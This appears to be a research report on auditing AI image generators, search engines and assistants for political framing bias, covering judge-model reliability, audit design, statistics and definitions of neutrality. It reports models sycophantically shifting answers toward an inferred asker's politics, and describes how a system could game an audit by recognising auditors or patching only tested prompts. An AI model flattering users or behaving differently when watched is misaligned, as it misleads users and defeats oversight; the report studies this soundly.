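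Across all the tests, some of which named the subject in text with no image, 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese questions advanced the official account, compared with 5.9 percent of answers to English ones. The figures were 18.7 percent in Chinese and 7.1 percent in English for Chinese models, and 6.4 and 1.6 percent for the two others, Pixtral-12B and a Llama model. The language of the question therefore changed every model's answers. The gap between Chinese and other models is less certain, because its size depends on who judges the answers, and with so few models it was not statistically significant.

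Across four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that advanced the official account rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent, while refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent. This makes the problem harder to detect, because a researcher who uses such a model to label pictures would notice a refusal but not a fluent answer that describes a protest as a parade.

The effect depended more on recognising the subject than on seeing its details. When the researchers reduced a photograph of the 1989 hunger strike to a silhouette, 9 of 54 descriptions still advanced the official account. None of the descriptions of a cat, a child or a formal portrait in silhouette did. A judge can therefore add its own account of a famous event to a picture that shows almost none of it.

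#### Models that judge other models

Yang and colleagues had two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each judge all 21,708 answers, and had three human experts label 200 of them as a check.

When Claude flagged an answer as state-aligned, the majority of the experts agreed 86 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.5. But Claude found only 44 percent of the answers that the experts had flagged, and GPT-5.5 found only 46 percent.

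This means the reported rates are too low. Claude flagged 10.9 percent of all answers. If 86 percent of those flags are right and they cover 44 percent of the real cases, the true rate is 10.9 × 0.86 / 0.44, or about 21 percent. This estimate is rough because it applies error rates from 200 selected answers to the whole set.

The experts agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused to answer (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on whether an answer advanced the official account (0.39). Arora and colleagues got a similar score, 0.393, for general frames in news pictures, though the two measures differ. Where people disagree this much, a machine label can at best match the majority opinion.

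### Checks before a machine label counts as evidence

Kim and Chen set three conditions for using a model to code a feature. People must agree about which pictures have it, the model must give consistent answers when asked repeatedly, and its answers must match the people's. They ran GPT-4o 20 times on each of their 40 test pictures and used its most frequent answer. They say researchers have to repeat these checks for each new subject, since a model that recognises conflict at an American protest may not recognise it at a border crossing. *Computational frame analysis revisited* similarly concluded that choosing a suitable model for text always required some human validation.

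Consistency is the weakest of these checks on its own. A model that always mistakes a suit for wealth is perfectly consistent.

Researchers who use a model to label frames should ask it about the same images in more than one language and question format, and treat any label that changes as unreliable. For each frame, they should also report how many real cases the model misses and how many of its flags are wrong, because a single accuracy figure can look good even when the model never finds a rare frame.

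The checks also have to cover each system under comparison. Suppose two image generators both show disorder in half of their protest pictures, but one makes photographic images and the other makes cartoons. If a judge detects 90 percent of the disorder in the photographic images but only 60 percent in the cartoons, and raises no false alarms, it will report disorder in 45 percent of the first generator's pictures and 30 percent of the second's, a gap that comes entirely from the judge. Yang and colleagues argue that their comparisons largely hold despite their judges' misses, but this is true only if the judges miss about the same share of cases in each group.

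Estimating the share of missed cases to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 pictures that people have assigned to the frame. If the frame appears in one picture in 20, people would have to label about 2,000 randomly chosen pictures to find that many. Two coders who don't know which system made each picture could do this in a few weeks, which is far less work than labelling every picture.

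## Designing an audit of a deployed system

Once researchers can label frames reliably, they can test whether a system favours one side. Suppose people accuse an AI assistant of illustrating marches for migrants' rights with peaceful crowds and marches for tighter border controls with scuffles. An auditor has to decide what to ask, where to ask it from, how many pictures to collect and what result would count as a slant. Writing these decisions down before collecting any pictures is safest, because an auditor who has seen the results can usually find a topic or wording that supports what they expected.

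### Topics and wordings

An auditor who chooses topics by a fixed rule avoids testing only the subjects where they expect trouble. For example, the auditor could take the 20 political subjects that appeared most often in the headlines of ten named news outlets over the previous month.

Each topic needs several wordings, written the way people type them. Search companies changed their image results after researchers reported that the results showed some professions as mostly male. Feng and Shah, in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, checked how far the change went on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex. According to the University of Washington, where they worked, a search for "CEO" returned men and women in proportions that matched current statistics, but adding "United States" returned fewer women. An audit that tested only "CEO" would have missed the drop. The drop doesn't prove that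 anyone corrected only the famous query, since a longer query also draws on different pages.

A question's wording also affects who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six text models political questionnaires that earlier audits had used. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. An equivalent opening from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 percent.

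Introducing the asker as a university researcher made almost no difference. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because the questions were multiple choice. They conclude that standard audits partly measure how a model adapts to an imagined auditor. Some of the shift could also have occurred because a model treated the conservative opening as an instruction to answer as a conservative would.

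Their experiment covered only text, but as a precaution an image audit can use prompts like "what happened at the march in Chicago on Saturday?" instead of "generate a neutral, photorealistic image of a protest", which few ordinary users would type. It can also repeat some requests with a stated political identity to see whether the pictures change.

### Paired requests

The clearest test of a slant is a pair of requests that differ in only one feature, such as the party, country or side. For example, an auditor could ask for "a march for migrants' rights in Chicago" and "a march for tighter border controls in Chicago". If the generator lets users fix the starting noise, both requests should use the same noise.

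Paired requests avoid the problem in Greene and colleagues' study of refusals, where the requests for each politician came largely from different headlines. But results can still differ because the two sides really differ. If border-control marches in Chicago had ended in scuffles more often, an accurate search engine would show more scuffles for them. This explanation is weaker for a generator asked to draw an imaginary march, so a difference there is harder to justify.

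### Location, account and access route

Auditors have to hold location constant, and how to do so depends on the system. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent 300 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their programming interfaces (APIs) and collected 31,200 answers. They sent every request twice under identical conditions to measure how much the cited websites vary by chance. Their index is the overlap between the websites cited in response to two identical requests, minus the overlap for requests from two different places. An index of 0 means location has no effect beyond chance.

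Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's sources depended on the location the application declared, down to the city, and not on the network the request came from. Gemini's sources changed with the country of the network, and the declared location had no effect. Between countries, Gemini's index was 0.43 for questions such as "best plumber near me" and still 0.23 for questions unrelated to place, such as which robot vacuum is best. A researcher in Toronto who tested Gemini on US politics with the location set to Ohio would therefore probably get sources chosen for Canada. Chen and Koudas mostly used small models and did not test the consumer apps, which may treat location differently.

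The API may give different results from the product people use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both their APIs and their chatbot interfaces. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions and changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Some of the difference could come from the model version, because the companies don't reveal exactly which one answers in the chatbot.

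These were text benchmarks. The difference could be larger for pictures, because the chatbot also determines whether any picture appears. An audit of what users see therefore has to go through the website or app. The precautions taken by Wang and colleagues would also suit an image audit. They used new accounts on the same subscription plan, turned off memory, opened a new browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question, and submitted each question to all the systems within seconds.

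Collecting data from websites is slow and leaves gaps. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, ran 351 Google searches and recovered an AI Overview from only 134 of them. In *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021), Yandex detected the automation on some queries and returned results to only 10 of the 34 browsers. An auditor should record every request that produced no picture, because a difference in how often a system shows pictures is itself a finding. For example, an assistant might illustrate 80 percent of answers about one side's marches and 30 percent of answers about the other's.

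Cost limits can also distort an audit. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant recommendations, limited Claude to two web searches per run to save money. Claude used both in 97.6 percent of the main runs, so it might have searched further without the limit. The paper discloses the limit and repeats the analysis without Claude.

### Labelling the pictures

The people or models that label the frames should not know which system or request produced a picture. The auditor can remove captions and source names and shuffle both halves of each pair into one set. Some pictures will still reveal the request, for instance through a readable placard, so the labelers should also record whether they guessed it.

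An audit of image search at the start of the pandemic shows why the list of frames needs a category for images that fit none of them. For *This is what a pandemic looks like* (2022), Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa had 166 automated browsers search for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese on five search engines on February 26, 2020. To code the images for five frames common in news, such as conflict and economic consequences, they answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 50 most frequent images from each search.

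Most English results were drawings of virus particles, which carried none of the five frames, and Bing's English results had no frames. Coders forced to pick a frame for each drawing would have created a false difference between the engines. The human-interest frame was the strongest overall, and it was about three times as strong in Russian and Chinese as in English. In Russian results on Western search engines, it often appeared as pictures of cats, some with tears in their eyes, probably because Russians were searching for whether cats could catch the disease.

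### How many pictures to collect

Suppose that 60 of 100 pictures of a march show disorder, and that the auditor is comparing this with a reference of 50 percent. The usual 95 percent interval for a share p measured on n pictures is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 0.60 ± 0.096, or from about 50 to 70 percent. The system might show disorder at the reference rate or in more than two thirds of its pictures. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.057, just short of the usual threshold, so 100 pictures are too few to settle the question.

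The number needed depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true share p₁ against a fixed reference p₀, at the 5 percent threshold, the auditor needs

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

An auditor needs 194 pictures to distinguish a 60 percent share from a fixed benchmark of 50 percent. Comparing two requests takes more pictures because both shares are uncertain. If one request produces pictures of disorder 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, the auditor needs 388 pictures from each.

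| True share showing disorder | Pictures needed against a fixed 50% | Pictures needed per request, if the other request's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,565 |
| 60% | 194 | 388 |
| 70% | 47 | 93 |
| 80% | 20 | 39 |

Halving the difference an auditor wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of pictures needed. Finding a 10-point gap on each of 20 topics separately would take 15,520 pictures. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, the collection would take 13 days without a break. The system could change in that time, so the auditor should alternate between the two halves of each pair instead of finishing one first. To test only whether the system favours one side overall, the auditor could collect 20 pictures per side on each of the 20 topics, for a total of 400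 per side.

#### Repeated and related pictures

These figures assume that each picture is an independent draw. This is true of an image generator given one fixed request, but not of pictures from different wordings of the same topic, which resemble each other. It is even less true of a search engine that returns the same photograph repeatedly.

A standard correction for similarity between pictures from the same wording divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures per wording and r is the correlation between pictures from the same wording. With 20 wordings, 10 pictures each and an r of 0.2, the 200 pictures carry as much information as about 71 independent ones, and the 95 percent confidence interval around a share of 60 percent widens from 53–67 to 49–71 percent. If a search engine returns the same picture every time for a given wording, r is 1 and the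 200 pictures carry only as much information as 20 independent ones. In that case, only more wordings would make the estimate more precise.

Repeated searches show how much results vary between users if they all run at the same time from the same network, as in Makhortykh and colleagues' audit of pictures of artificial intelligence. When a photograph recurs, the auditor should count every appearance when describing what users see, but treat it as one picture when calculating the result's uncertainty.

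#### Many topics, many tests

If an audit tests 20 topics, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent even if the system has no slant. An accuser who reports only the topic that raised the alarm has therefore not shown that the system is slanted.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5 percent. It requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false alarms but keeps their expected share of the reported findings to 5 percent. Its thresholds are 0.05 × 1/20, 0.05 × 2/20 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, Holm's method keeps one finding and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three. Holm's method suits an accusation about a particular topic,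 while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey looking for topics to investigate further. Stricter thresholds require more pictures. Detecting a rate of 60 percent against an expected 50 percent takes about 371 pictures at a threshold of 0.0025, compared with 194 at 0.05.

### Skew and distance from a reference

A slant is easier to compare between topics as a single number. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), on LinkedIn's search for job candidates, uses a measure called skew:

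skew = ln(share in the output / share in the reference)

Skew is 0 when the shares match, positive when the system shows a frame too often, and negative when it shows the frame too rarely. A share of 60 percent against 50 gives a skew of 0.18. Because of the logarithm, doubling and halving a share give equal and opposite values, 0.69 and −0.69.

Skew can be misleading for rare frames. A frame that goes from 1 to 2 percent of pictures has the same skew as one that goes from 40 to 80 percent, and a frame that never appears has a skew of minus infinity. Auditors should report both shares alongside every skew value.

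Skew also covers one frame at a time. For several frames, the same paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the skews, weighting each by its frame's share of the output:

distance = Σ output share × ln(output share / reference share)

Suppose the reference for marches is 50 percent peaceful crowd, 30 percent disorder and 20 percent police force, and a system shows 30, 60 and 10 percent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference is 0.3 × ln 0.6 + 0.6 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or 0.19. Few readers will know whether that is a lot. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares is easier to understand. Here it is 30 percent, the proportion of pictures that would have to change frame to match the reference.

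The divergence measures how far the output is from the reference but not in which direction. If the reference is 50 percent for each of two frames, the divergence is the same whichever frame the system underuses. It also never falls below zero, so chance alone makes it positive. With three frames and 100 pictures, a system whose underlying rates matched the reference perfectly would still score about 0.01 on average.

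For ranked results, the LinkedIn paper calculates the divergence for the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, then averages these values, giving more weight to shorter lists. The divergence for the first result has about three and a half times the weight of the divergence for the top ten. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) notes that the highest and lowest skew describe only the best-treated and worst-treated groups, while the averaged divergence covers all groups.

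All these figures depend on the reference, which is rarely as reliable as the one in *Invisible to the Machine*, a complete census of the restaurants, cafés and bars in a market. There is no such census of what marches look like.

Most people will not read a table of skews. Ding and colleagues showed 291 Americans either a data table or composite portraits. Both conveyed the generator's biases equally well, but the portraits took much less time to view. Averaging 400 protest scenes would produce a blur, though. A grid of pictures drawn at random from each half of a pair would work better, and readers could check the labels themselves.

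### Repeating the audit

One round of data collection describes a system over only a few days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Filters can change just as suddenly, as Greene and colleagues found during the 2024 US election.

The auditor needs to separate such changes from ordinary variation. Chen and Koudas repeated their requests from the same connection three days apart and found that the cited websites barely changed, with an index of 0.01 to 0.05. An image audit could send a core set of identical requests every week, and send it twice on the same day to measure ordinary variation. It should also add new wordings in each round, since a company could correct the results for the old ones.

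### Finding which part of the system causes a slant

A gap between paired requests shows that a system treats them differently, but not why. To find the cause, researchers swap or hold constant one part of the system at a time.

#### Rewriting

To isolate the effect of prompt revision, researchers give the original and the rewritten request to the same image generator. Urman and colleagues did this and traced many national clichés to the rewriting. The design is strong because each request serves as its own comparison. Suppose an auditor tests 200 requests this way, and the rewriting turns 30 peaceful scenes into disorder and 10 disorderly scenes into peaceful ones. The other 160 keep their frame. Only the 40 that changed carry information about the rewriting, and if it had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about twice in 1,000 tries.

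Urman and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each word in the picture descriptions. In each generator, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common after rewriting and only one or two became rarer. The method needs the rewritten text, and it uses open generators in place of the company's own. It can therefore show that the rewritten wording shifts pictures in one direction, but not exactly how far it shifts them in the commercial product.

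#### Ranking

To isolate a ranker's effect, researchers can give it a collection with equal numbers of items from each side, so that the collection can't cause a tilt. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) did this for text, using about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, which groups left- and right-leaning coverage of the same story. The study kept only groups with as many articles from the left as from the right. An AI model then wrote 3,723 pairs of search queries. The queries in each pair were about the same aspect of the same story, but one sounded left-leaning and the other right-leaning. For example, one query about raising the minimum wage asked how it would help low-income workers, and the other asked about job losses.

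They tested six retrieval systems. Five compare vectors, as modern image search does, and the sixth, BM25, matches words. For the top k results, they measured

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / k

so that −1 means only left-leaning articles and 1 means only right-leaning ones. With ten results, every system gave the right-leaning query a higher lean than its left-leaning twin. The gaps ran from 0.023 to 0.045, and all were statistically significant.

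Those gaps are small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in a list of ten results changes the list's lean by 0.2, so the largest gap equals one such replacement in every four or five lists, and the smallest gap equals one in about nine lists.

The researchers also took 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums and used AI models to sort them into liberal and conservative. When they counted only the articles that two AI judges both found relevant, the gaps ranged from 0.069 to 0.195. But only about 7 percent of the retrieved articles met that standard, so these gaps rest on a few articles per question. When they counted all ten results, the gaps were smaller, and BM25's was not significant.

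Partisan vocabulary does not seem to fully explain the gaps. In the paired test, they stayed about the same after the researchers adjusted for words that one side uses more. In the Reddit test, the same adjustment left only three of the five vector-based systems with a significant gap.

The same design would work for photographs. The auditor would collect, say, 50 pictures of disorder and 50 of peaceful crowds from each of many marches, matched for sharpness and size, and search them with paired left- and right-leaning queries. If the left-leaning query produces a lean of −0.1 and the right-leaning one 0.3, the difference of 0.4 measures how strongly the results shift with the query's slant, and the average of 0.1 measures the tilt that everyone receives. Only this tilt would add up across all users.

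Outsiders can run this test only on rankers that let them supply their own collection, such as open models or OpenAI's vector model, which Tang and colleagues accessed through its API. They can't run it on Google Images, which does not accept a substitute collection. The test also measures only the ranker, not the collection it normally searches.

#### The assistant's choice

An assistant may then choose among the results. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) tested this step with text in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They set the mix of left-leaning and right-leaning documents at each position and recorded which of two answers four open models picked. In 17 of 24 settings, a weighted sum of the mixes predicted how the answers would lean for new combinations. The weights differed between models, and at some positions a document pushed the answer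 away from its own side. For images, an auditor could give a vision-language model the same candidates in every possible order, which would separate a preference for a frame from the preference for the first image that Seo found.

An audit should count refusals separately at every step. In Zhao and colleagues' scoring, a refusal adds nothing to either side, so a system that refused every question would get a bias score of zero. They therefore advise reading the score together with the share of questions answered.

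### Measuring bias and judging fairness

Whether Tang and colleagues found a fault is debatable. Someone who asks how a higher minimum wage helps workers may well want articles explaining how. Tang and colleagues measured the lean of the results, but calling it unfair requires a view about what the results should be.

Smith and colleagues centre their 2026 survey of research on image generators on this distinction. They use "bias" for a measured disparity, with no claim about what would be right. Judging fairness also requires a target, such as equal shares or the real proportions, and a reason for choosing it. They use "target fairness" for measuring only the distance to the target. "Threshold fairness" also requires a rule, set in advance, for how much deviation is acceptable. They found that most studies stop at bias or target fairness, and that researchers rarely justify targets such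 as a 50–50 split.

Suppose the target is 50 percent disorder and the auditor accepts anything from 40 to 60 percent. A system passes only if its whole confidence interval lies within that range. A system that shows disorder in 60 of 100 pictures has an interval from about 50 to 70 percent, so it has not passed, but it hasn't clearly failed either. The auditor would need about 263 pictures to give a system with a true share of exactly 50 percent an 80 percent chance of passing.

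Without such a rule, a small audit tends to favor the company. If a system shows disorder 60 percent of the time, a sample of 20 pictures will seldom differ significantly from 50 percent, and the company can say that the audit found no bias. Under a threshold rule, 20 pictures are too few to show that the system is within the range, so the company has a reason to allow larger audits.

Smith and colleagues consider target fairness enough for an exploratory study or a comparison of models. They want thresholds wherever someone claims that a system is fair, for instance to certify it, and warn that without them any reduction in a gap can look like success. Even with a threshold, a company can hit a target such as 50–50 and still serve one group badly.

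### What outsiders cannot see

An outside audit measures how the system answers the auditor's requests rather than users' requests. Only the company has the logs of what users asked and which pictures they saw. If most users ask about the subject in words the auditor did not think of, the audit can be accurate for the requests it tested and still miss the pictures users usually see.

Auditors also can't observe personalisation directly. A new account with memory switched off shows what a first-time user would see, but someone with two years of conversations may see different pictures. Auditors can build accounts with invented political histories, though these will be cruder than real ones. They can't see the ranking signals, the candidate pictures that the system rejected, or whether the company is testing two versions on different users. Wang and colleagues say their controls could not rule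 out such testing.

Some kinds of access would help a great deal without exposing users:

- a random sample of the pictures shown beside answers on a published list of topics, with the user's identity removed
- the candidate pictures and their scores for requests that the auditor sends
- the rewritten text behind every generated image
- a dated record of changes to the model, the filters and the ranking
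- permission to send automated requests without bans or rate limits

A sample of real user queries would help the auditor most, because it would replace guesses about what people ask. But the company would draw the sample, so an independent party would have to check how the company drew it.

### How a company could game an audit

A company that knows the test requests could correct only those, and the results for "CEO" show what this would look like from outside. Auditors can make this harder by publishing their method but withholding some of the wordings until they have collected the data. A much larger gap on the withheld wordings than on the published ones would be evidence of selective correction.

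A company could also recognise the auditor and respond with a more careful version of its system. Automated browsers often use data-centre addresses, and some search engines already detect and block them. To test for this, auditors can recruit volunteers to send the same requests from their own phones, then compare the pictures the volunteers get with those the automated browsers get.

A system could also pass the audit in other ways while still framing events through its images. It could refuse requests on sensitive topics, leaving fewer pictures to count, or always put the same frame first in a balanced set of ten pictures. A generator could produce equal numbers of peaceful and disorderly scenes for both marches but make the peaceful crowds at one of them sparse and sullen. Counting frames would show no difference between the marches, so coders would also need to record crowd size and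 expression to detect the bias.

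## What neutrality could mean for a set of images

An auditor who finds disorder in 60 percent of a system's protest pictures needs a reference to judge whether that is too many. Choosing one requires a definition of neutral, and there are at least six coherent ones. A neutral set could match the facts of the world, match the pictures that exist, give rival sides equal space, contain nothing that reveals a side, leave viewers' opinions unchanged on average, or show what the user asked for.

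### Ten pictures of 1,000 demonstrations

Suppose a country has 1,000 demonstrations in a year and violence breaks out at 50 of them, or 5 percent, but 40 percent of the news photographs show violence. If every photograph from a violent demonstration shows the violence, then violent demonstrations yield, on average, nearly 13 times as many photographs each as peaceful ones. A user then asks an assistant for ten pictures of the year's demonstrations.

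| Standard | Pictures showing violence, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Match the facts of the world | 0 or 1 |
| Match the available pictures | 4 |
| Give violent and peaceful scenes equal space | 5 |
| Reveal no side | Depends on which pictures each side's outlets favour |
| Leave opinions unmoved on average | Unknown without an experiment |
| Follow the request | 10 if the user asked for clashes, 0 if for peaceful marches, otherwise open |

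These numbers are invented, but the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 produced similar ones. ACLED, a nonprofit that tracks political violence and protest, found no violence or destruction by demonstrators at more than 93 percent of the protests. *93% of Black Lives Matter Protests Have Been Peaceful* (Mansoor, 2020) reports more than 7,750 demonstrations.

Gondwe and Bhowmik (2022), in *Visual Representation of the 2020 Black Lives Matter Protests*, collected 50 pictures from each of three US news sites and 50 from ordinary people's Twitter accounts. They coded the emotional expression as violence in 43 of the Fox News pictures, 11 of MSNBC's and 7 of CNN's, which together make up 41 percent of the news pictures, but in only one from Twitter. In a set of ten pictures, about one, four or five would then show violence under the first three rows of the table, as in the invented example.

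The figure for photographs is much less reliable than the count of demonstrations. Gondwe and Bhowmik warn that their sample is too small to generalise from. They also counted 97 of the 200 pictures as depicting violence, while their counts of emotional expression add up to 62, so even within one study the result depends on how one codes a picture. *Framing a Movement*, which examined 510 tweets from 13 US outlets about the same protests, found that civil liberties, rather than law and order, was a dominant frame.

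### Matching the facts of the world

To apply this standard, an auditor needs a count of events and a definition of violence, and then compares the share of violent events in the pictures with their share in the count. If 5 percent of demonstrations are violent, ten pictures drawn at random will include no violence 60 percent of the time, one violent picture 32 percent of the time, and three or more about 1 percent of the time. Three violent pictures in a single set are therefore good evidence of a breach, but detecting a smaller excess requires many sets.

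Critics can object that the share depends on what one counts. ACLED's figure for 2020 implies that about 7 percent of demonstrations were violent. Courthouse News divides 220 violent cases by 2,400 locations and gets just under 10 percent. In an article in The Spokesman-Review, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Jeremy Pressman analysed 7,305 events. Police made arrests at 5 percent of them and used tear gas or similar chemicals at 2.5 percent, and protesters or bystanders were injured at 1.6 percent.

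This disagreement hardly matters for a set of ten pictures, because any share from 1.6 to 10 percent means at most one picture of violence. Severity is a bigger problem. Gigafact reports that 96 percent of the events in Chenoweth and Pressman's data had no injuries or property damage, but also that estimates of the damage after George Floyd's murder run from $1 billion to $2 billion. Someone who weighted each demonstration by the damage it caused would choose pictures of violence for nearly all ten places.

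It is best to let the user's question determine what to count when choosing images. A user who asks what the 2020 demonstrations were like should get pictures in proportion to the number of events or marchers, and a user who asks what the demonstrations cost should see burned shops. Pictures of violence should also reflect who was violent toward whom. Chenoweth and Pressman found that most of the violence was against the protesters, so an accurate picture of violence in 2020 would often show an injured marcher.

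### Matching the available pictures

To test for neutrality, an auditor can compare the system's output with the whole collection it chose from. If 40 percent of the images in the collection show violence and 80 percent of the top results do, the ranking has added 40 percentage points. The company that runs the system has the data for this test, but outsiders usually have to substitute a collection of their own.

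A system can pass and still mislead people, because the collection reflects the choices of photographers and editors. In the example, a perfectly faithful system shows violence eight times as often as it happened. The result also depends on whose pictures go into the collection. Drawing ten of Gondwe and Bhowmik's Fox News pictures would give eight or nine violent ones, while drawing ten of their Twitter pictures would usually give none.

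This is therefore a poor definition of a neutral answer, but it is still the right test of a ranker because it separates what the software did from what the press did. That distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to fix the software or the collection.

An image generator has no collection to choose from, and companies rarely publish their training pictures, so its images must be compared with something else. *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write many variations on an ambiguous prompt, then scores the generator by comparing the spread of its images with the spread of those texts. A search procedure repeatedly alters the prompts and keeps those with the worst scores, which finds gaps that nobody thought to test. But this makes the language model's texts the reference, so if they mostly describe protests as riots, a generator that draws riots will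 score well.

### Giving rival sides equal space

Equal space for each side is the definition of neutrality that needs the least data to test. The auditor lists the sides, has coders assign each picture to one, and tests whether the shares differ from an even split. Counting pictures does not detect differences in quality, however, such as sharp pictures for one side and blurred ones for the other. Smith and colleagues treat equal quality across groups as a separate kind of fairness, called performance parity.

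In the example, an even split shows violence ten times as often as it occurred. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call the general problem "both-sidesism", in which a system presents a less credible view as equally valid. The number of sides is also arbitrary. If an auditor replaces "violent" and "peaceful" with "peaceful", "violence by protesters" and "violence by police", giving each equal space makes six or seven pictures in ten violent instead of five, for the same demonstrations.

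Defenders of equal space can limit it to disputes about values. How many demonstrations turned violent is a question of fact, and an even split of pictures gives the wrong answer. People can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether the police should have more power to break up demonstrations, so five pictures for each side is defensible there. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes how experts wrote rules for judging text answers, similarly counts false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a failure of neutrality.

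### Revealing no side

A set could also count as neutral if nobody could tell from it which side had chosen the pictures. To learn what each side's choices look like, the auditor needs pictures from outlets on both sides. The set passes if the leave-out estimator stays near 0.5, or if people who see the pictures guess the side no better than chance.

*Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* describes a system in which one model matches images to an article's text and another scores how biased each image is. The system then replaces the article's picture with one that has a lower bias score. Bernard and Pleimling call the early results promising, and they proposed having people check that the new text and images keep the meaning of the originals.

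A tool like this could remove the subject along with the slant. Fire, vehicles, protest signs and armed police each marked one side's coverage of the 2020 protests, and a picture with none of these would show only people standing in a street. The test also misses any distortion that both sides share.

One way to avoid blandness is to apply the test to the whole set, so that pictures typical of one side offset pictures typical of the other. But this amounts to giving each side equal space, with the same risk of false balance. The test works better for choosing a single thumbnail beside an article, where the text provides the information and the picture only has to avoid favoring a side.

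### Leaving opinions unmoved on average

This standard concerns effects, so an auditor can't check it by counting pictures. The auditor has to run an experiment in which some people see the text with the pictures and others see the text alone. If the two groups differ by more than an agreed tolerance, the pictures breach the standard.

If the pictures have no effect, an auditor needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations. A tolerance of 0.1 is too loose, because the largest gap between Democrat-typical and Republican-typical pictures in Caprini's experiment was 0.09. Tightening the tolerance to 0.05 takes about 6,900 people per group.

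Caprini chose neutral pictures whose features were typical of neither side's outlets, but the results suggest that such a picture can still have effects closer to those of one side's pictures. On the Iran nuclear deal, the forecasts of people who saw the neutral picture differed by 0.28 points from those of people who saw the Democrat-typical picture and by 2.33 points from those of people who saw the Republican-typical one.

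The neutral group's average was higher than the other two, at 1.31 points above their midpoint, with a standard error of about 0.83 calculated from Caprini's figures. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 11 percent of the time. On inflation, the neutral group's average was 1.74 points above the midpoint, a gap that chance would equal or exceed about 6 percent of the time. On police budgets, it was close to the midpoint. When Caprini adjusts only for people's earlier opinions, the 2.33-point gap on Iran shrinks to 1.83 and is no longer significant (p = 0.22).

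So the two standards may give different results here, but the experiment doesn't prove that they do. Caprini also had no group that saw the text without a picture, so we don't know which picture, if any, left opinions unchanged. If the neutral picture did, the picture of Biden smiling nearly did too, although it is typical of Democrat-leaning outlets.

The average can also stay the same while groups move in opposite directions. Suppose a system showed half its users Caprini's picture of riot gear and the other half the burning cars. Compared with the neutral picture, the average preferred cut to police budgets would be only 0.5 points smaller, but it would be 1.0 points larger among Democrats and 1.1 points smaller among Republicans. These shifts are small enough to be chance, but a larger version of the same pattern would pass the test while moving the parties further apart.

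An auditor can fix that by testing each party separately. A harder objection is that good information ought to change minds. If people wrongly believe that half of all demonstrations are violent, an accurate set of pictures should change their view. A measured shift in opinion is therefore a reason to look at the pictures more closely, but it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with them.

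### Following the request

Neutrality could mean matching the request, in which case ten violent pictures are the right answer to "clashes at this year's demonstrations". An auditor needs only the request and the pictures to check whether the system dropped or added anything. The rewriting that turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a man with a koala failed this standard twice, because it lost the word "opposition" and added the koala.

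Most requests, however, don't specify a frame. A system might choose one by guessing the user's politics. Fisher and colleagues call this "reflective neutrality" because the system mirrors each user's bias instead of imposing its own. They note that it may reinforce what people already believe and reduce their exposure to opposing views.

Text models already adapt to their users' politics, but unevenly. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the six models moved about eight times as far to the right for a conservative asker as to the left for a progressive one. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved the most.

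These problems go away if the system follows what the user wrote and ignores what it infers about the user. It then needs another standard for whatever the words leave open. Fisher and colleagues call giving everyone the same response "uniform neutrality". Its drawback is that nobody gets an answer tailored to them.

### When there is room for only one picture

A set of 20 pictures can match a 5 percent share exactly if one of them is violent. A 40 percent share needs at least five pictures, and an even split needs at least two. A single picture either shows violence or doesn't, so it can't match any of these shares. An assistant that puts one photograph beside an answer can deal with this in four ways.

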